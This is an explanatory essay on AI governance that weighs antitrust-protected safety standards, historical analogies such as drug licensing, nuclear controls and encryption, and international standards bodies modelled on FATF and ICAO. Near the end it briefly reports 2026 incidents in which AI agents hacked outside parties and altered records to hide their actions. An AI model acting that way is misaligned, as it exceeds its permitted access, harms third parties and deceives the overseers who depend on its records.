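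Hanley and Rao propose that, until Congress regulates AI, the companies work on safety through a standards body under government supervision, without an antitrust exemption. The body could decide which tests a model should pass before a developer uses it to build its successor. This might slow development, but the companies would not have agreed on a speed or a release date. American law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust damages if their procedures are open and balanced, but it doesn't extend that protection to the companies that take part.

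Companies can capture standards bodies too. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association voted on whether to allow plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wires, in its electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 new members to attend the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to the leading steel conduit maker's conduct. If Congress had given the steel companies a broad antitrust exemption, the plastic conduit maker that sued might have had no case.

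Hanley and Rao's approach is therefore safer than a broad exemption, but a voluntary standard can't stop a developer that ignores it. If companies still avoided safety talks because they feared lawsuits, Congress could add a narrow protection:

> For two years, AI developers may agree on the safety tests that a model must pass before they use or release it. They may not discuss prices, customers, wages or release dates. Any developer may join on equal terms. An FTC official must attend every meeting, and the FTC must publish the minutes within 30 days. A company that the agreement unfairly excludes may sue for damages.

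This would protect joint safety tests, but an agreement among developers to pause would remain open to challenge under the Sherman Act. Developers that wanted a pause could still ask Congress to impose one on the whole industry, including competitors that would never have signed an agreement.

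## What can comparisons with earlier technologies show about AI?

Anyone who calls for an "FDA for AI" is arguing by analogy. They reason that because AI resembles an earlier technology in some ways, regulating it similarly would have similar effects. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for telling which arguments of this kind succeed.

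### What an argument by analogy needs

Even many similarities prove little on their own. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that some have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they were inhabited too, but he had no evidence that these features produce life.

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out stricter conditions in 1966. Adapted to regulation, they require:

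1. a feature that AI shares with the earlier technology or its industry;
2. a reason to think that this feature helped to produce the past result;
3. no known difference that would stop the same cause from having the same effect.

Scientists can sometimes use an analogy without knowing why it holds. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He knew that metal points attracted electricity and guessed that they would also attract lightning, although he couldn't explain why. "Let the experiment be made," he wrote, and he was right. Testing a law is much slower and more expensive than testing a metal rod, so an argument about regulation depends more on explaining why the comparison should hold.

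A comparison with an earlier technology has to include the institutions of the time as well as the machines. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) separate consequences that come from a technology's mechanism from those that depend on human choices. The printing press inevitably made it possible to produce thousands of identical texts, but it helped to split the Catholic Church only because people translated religious works and local princes protected the reformers. Most claims about power concern the second kind of consequence. AT&T's telephone monopoly, for example, depended partly on the company refusing to connect its competitors and on regulators letting it buy many of them.

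### From drug licences to AI licences

Lee writes in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* that regulation "naturally favors incumbents" when it raises barriers before latecomers catch up. Drug approval seems to support this, since the 1962 law weakened small American drug companies and left large ones better off. Would licensing AI models protect OpenAI and Google in the same way?

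Like drug regulation, AI regulation would require developers to pay for evidence before selling a product. The fixed cost of clinical trials probably caused the past result in drug regulation, and an AI evaluation might also cost about the same for every developer.

But a fixed cost keeps newcomers out only if it is large compared with the other costs of entering the market. Suppose an evaluation costs $20 million. That adds 2% to the costs of a developer spending $1 billion on a new frontier model, but it raises the costs of a start-up adapting an open-weight model from $5 million to $25 million. The licence would therefore protect OpenAI from the start-up much more than from Google.

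Several differences could weaken the link further. Patents kept copies of new drugs off the market for years, whereas competitors can match an AI model within months. Users can also download an unlicensed model from abroad, which makes a licence less valuable to the companies that have one. A legislature can exempt small developers or pay for their tests.

Telephone equipment is a counterexample from the same country and period. From the late 1970s manufacturers had to register their devices with the FCC, a kind of licence, yet registration helped newcomers compete with Western Electric. Registration tested devices against published technical standards, and it replaced AT&T's power to decide what customers could plug in.

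The comparisons support only a narrower claim, that large developers will probably gain an advantage over small ones if every developer has to buy the same expensive evaluation for each model. This claim has little bearing on licences that are cheap or use a public standard. Legislators can still act on it by making evaluations free for small developers, and can check after a year how many of those developers have given up.

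### RAND's four comparisons

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, makes a broader comparison for the American research organisation RAND. It covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules for AI, and also because they differ so much from one another. The study recounts how people tried to govern each technology, lists its similarities to and differences from AI, and asks when its model would fit. This table shows the characteristics that Vermeer considers most relevant, with genetic engineering as it stood in the 1970s:

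| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

One of the study's three themes is agreement on norms, or a shared view of how people should develop and use a technology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and many voluntarily halted the riskiest experiments. In 1975 about 140 people, including Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety restrictions, after which the research resumed. Agreement on editing human embryos was weaker. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, and other researchers had known about the work but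 hadn't stopped it.

The history of encryption shows how agreement on controlling a technology can collapse. In the 1970s academics invented public key cryptography, a method that made strong encryption practical for ordinary communications. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign messages, feared it would no longer be able to read them. After failing to intimidate researchers, it began talks in 1979 with universities, which accepted a limited security review of their work. Banks and online shops later came to need encryption, and the government kept its export controls on it without their support. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The government dismantled most of the controls within a few years.

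A second theme is that physical things are much easier to control than information. Export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined foreign users obtained it anyway. American software companies lost customers to foreign competitors, and the weaker encryption made for export left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

The third theme is partnership between governments and private organisations. The American government paid for early internet research, bought some of the first systems and handed its main network to private companies in 1995. Engineers set the technical standards through open discussion. Vermeer thinks this may be a best case, but it also limited what elected governments could do. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards, once refused an American request to change them so that officials could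 lawfully read communications.

Vermeer then sets out when each model would suit AI. The nuclear model fits if AI threatens widespread harm, requires large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. The internet model fits if the risks are minimal. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, the genetic engineering model may work, and the history of encryption is a warning against heavy-handed controls. Even a pause like the one before Asilomar would need agreement about the risks. A 2023 proposal to pause large AI experiments lacked that agreement, and many who signed it ignored it.

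These conditions are more useful than a general claim that AI is or isn't like nuclear weapons. But a single model can meet different conditions at different times. Inspectors can find the data centre where a developer trains a frontier model, but some months later anyone who can rent a few chips may be able to run an open-weight model with similar abilities. Nuclear-style controls might delay a dangerous ability, but a government would still need a plan for afterwards.

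The study is also mainly about risk, security and innovation, and its cases look different when judged by who gained power. The failure of encryption controls was a defeat for the NSA, but it let ordinary people and companies keep secrets from governments. The internet began as an open network, but Vermeer reports that internet service providers later consolidated and that some people think the internet has lost its early competitive character.

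### The cases people remember

A study of current proposals can reasonably focus on regulatory models that people already want to copy. But that selection can't show how often each kind of rule works, because failed attempts leave fewer institutions to study or imitate.

Studying only successful regulation can make a policy look effective when it made no difference. Suppose governments tried to regulate 40 technologies and succeeded with ten. Nine of the ten successes involved a partnership with industry, so anyone who studied only those ten would recommend partnerships. But 27 of the 30 failures also involved one, so the success rate was 25% with a partnership (9 out of 36) and 25% without one (1 out of 4).

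Vermeer avoids part of this problem by including encryption and the gene-edited babies. Governance efforts that created weak institutions, or none, are easier to overlook. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) judged that governments had for decades failed to regulate technologies such as lethal autonomous weapons and synthetic biology effectively. The United Nations began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013, and talks on a binding treaty have recently suffered a setback, according to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Those talks may be a better guide to an AI treaty than the nuclear agreements that succeeded.

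People also disagree about which cases were successes. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which Vermeer counts as an unequivocal success of nuclear governance, although the Cuban missile crisis suggests that luck helped. According to Hatz, such disputes are hard to settle because nuclear history happened only once and nobody can rerun it without the treaties.

Advocates can pick whichever comparison supports the remedy they want. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 comparisons for AI, including a tool for concentrating power and a tool for resisting it. In copyright lawsuits, artists have described image generators as collage machines that store compressed copies of their work. The developers' defenders instead compare training to inspecting and measuring paintings, which would make it easier to argue that training is legal.

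Such descriptions can affect policy, though perhaps not by much. In a 2011 study that the institute describes, people who read crime described as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing than people who read it described as a "virus". Most of those who read "virus" still favoured tougher policing.

An article published by the Rockefeller Foundation warns that phrases such as "an FDA for AI" emphasise some features of AI and obscure others. It gives the example of Vietnam, which people compared to the earlier crises of Munich and Korea despite the differences. But there is hardly any evidence about AI laws to use instead of historical comparisons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends case comparisons as a standard method in economics, law and public health. It cites oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data, and adds that AI companies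 do not necessarily have the same motives. The comparison is a reason to require disclosure from AI developers, but it is not evidence that they have lied.

Asking advocates which case counts against their own remedy can help limit the bias. For example, anyone who wants nuclear-style controls on AI should be able to explain why those controls wouldn't fail as the encryption controls did.

### Differences that affect every comparison

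AI has more uses than almost any earlier technology. This makes it hard to approve for a single stated use, as regulators do with drugs, and hard to assign to one agency. Electricity also had countless uses, and governments wrote separate rules for power stations, wiring and appliances. They could divide AI in a similar way, with medical regulators overseeing AI that diagnoses patients and financial regulators overseeing AI that makes loans. This approach would work well for safety but less well for limiting concentrated power, because no regulator would see a developer's influence across all industries.

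The most often mentioned difference between AI and earlier technologies is speed. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI may transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) says that AI's abilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, they would grow about 11-fold and 28-fold, respectively, over a two-year Congress. By comparison, the government's case against AT&T took almost a decade from complaint to break-up.

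Existing institutions can move quickly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that fights money laundering, adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments had founded it in 1989, and banks and officials were already used to following its standards. Some rules also need little updating. A ban on cloud companies selling their own AI models wouldn't need to be revised every time the models improved, whereas a compute threshold might.

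AI could replace the people who enforce the rules, and this is the hardest difference from earlier technologies to address. Those technologies made some officials more powerful, but governments still needed inspectors, judges and soldiers, who could refuse to cooperate. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by refusing to accept weak evidence. An AI system in her place might have approved the drug as soon as a superior told it to. None of the telephone, drug or nuclear cases shows how rules work when nobody enforcing them can refuse to cooperate.

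Governments can choose to keep people in those jobs, but the leader who makes that choice might gain from replacing them. A law that reserves certain decisions for people would have to pass before that leader can block it. AI could also strengthen enforcement by letting a small agency examine a large company's records, though the agency would probably have to buy its AI from one of the companies it inspects.

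Finally, no single event has settled public opinion about AI. Hiroshima and later Chernobyl made people fear nuclear technology to a degree that Vermeer doubts AI will ever match. In one of the serious incidents of 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and altered records to hide what they had done, according to Trager (2026). Anthropic's models had also hacked outsiders, but both companies largely resumed training after strengthening their safeguards, the Center for American Progress reports. Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI.

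Regulation doesn't always require a disaster. The scientists at Asilomar agreed on restrictions before anyone was harmed, and common carriage for telephones didn't follow a catastrophe. A disaster also doesn't guarantee good rules. When electric wires killed people in New York in the 1880s, Thomas Edison called for a ban on alternating current, which his competitors sold. Concentrated power may never produce a clear warning, because it can grow through many ordinary contracts and purchases. A successful coup would be obvious, but it might remove from office the people who could have legislated against another one.

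### Standards bodies in finance and aviation

The drug and nuclear models depend on inspectors who can examine a company or a plant. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, the Oxford researcher Robert Trager proposed an international body that would assess governments instead. He sees little hope of a binding treaty between the United States and China for now, but thinks countries could set up a standards body within months.

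The proposal has several models. One is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which grew out of a wartime agreement in 1944, as [Re]Group Playbook's *You Gotta Improvise On Something* recounts. Others are the International Maritime Organization, which sets standards for shipping, and the FATF. None of them inspects companies. They check whether governments regulate companies properly. A version for AI would work like this:

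1. Governments found the body through a declaration at a summit, which is faster than negotiating a treaty.
2. They agree on safety standards. These might ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict oversight.
3. The body certifies countries whose laws meet the standards and publicly names those whose laws don't.
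4. Members can refuse to import AI from companies whose supply chains run through a badly regulated country, or to export chips, cloud services and the most capable models to it.

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggested an earlier version in which a country might have to adopt both kinds of trade limit to be certified.

The FATF shows how such a list can have force. Its members apply extra checks to transactions with blacklisted countries, and banks that make mistakes risk billions of dollars in fines, so many stop doing business there. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

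Those figures also show that it shares power unevenly. Roughly 160 jurisdictions have promised to follow standards without being full members of the body that adopts them. In aviation, every member country has a vote in the assembly, but a smaller council adopts the standards, and the countries most important to air transport have a special claim to council seats.

An AI body would spread power somewhat further than the present arrangement, in which the United States and China matter most. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea could withhold memory, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials, so these countries would gain a say in how the United States and China regulate AI. A country that supplies nothing essential would gain much less, and a careful start-up there could lose access to chips because of its government's failings.

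Trager argues that compliance would be easy to check because laws are public. Reading California's statutes would show that a reporting duty exists, but not whether developers obey it. Trager would also collect data from compute suppliers and some information directly from developers, which would help, but the body would still depend on what those companies chose to record. Blacklisting the United States would hurt members far more than blacklisting a small country, since most would be cutting themselves off from the best models.

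A national version could concentrate power more directly. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the AI industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on a regulator for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, a private body funded by American stockbrokers and supervised by a federal agency. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so it depends little on any one of them. An AI version might have five important members, each able to threaten to withhold its money and expertise. One test that Fist and colleagues set for any new AI policy is that it shouldn't create a regulator that people could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. A plan for a regulator that the leading developers financed and helped to run would have trouble passing that test.

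As proposed, these bodies would mostly coordinate countries and companies that already have power. Trager's could do more if its standards covered who controls AI as well as how dangerous it is, for instance by requiring countries to ban secret loyalties. It could also give votes to countries that have no chips to withhold. But the body's power would come from countries that can withhold chips, and they would have less reason to join if they had to give up more votes.
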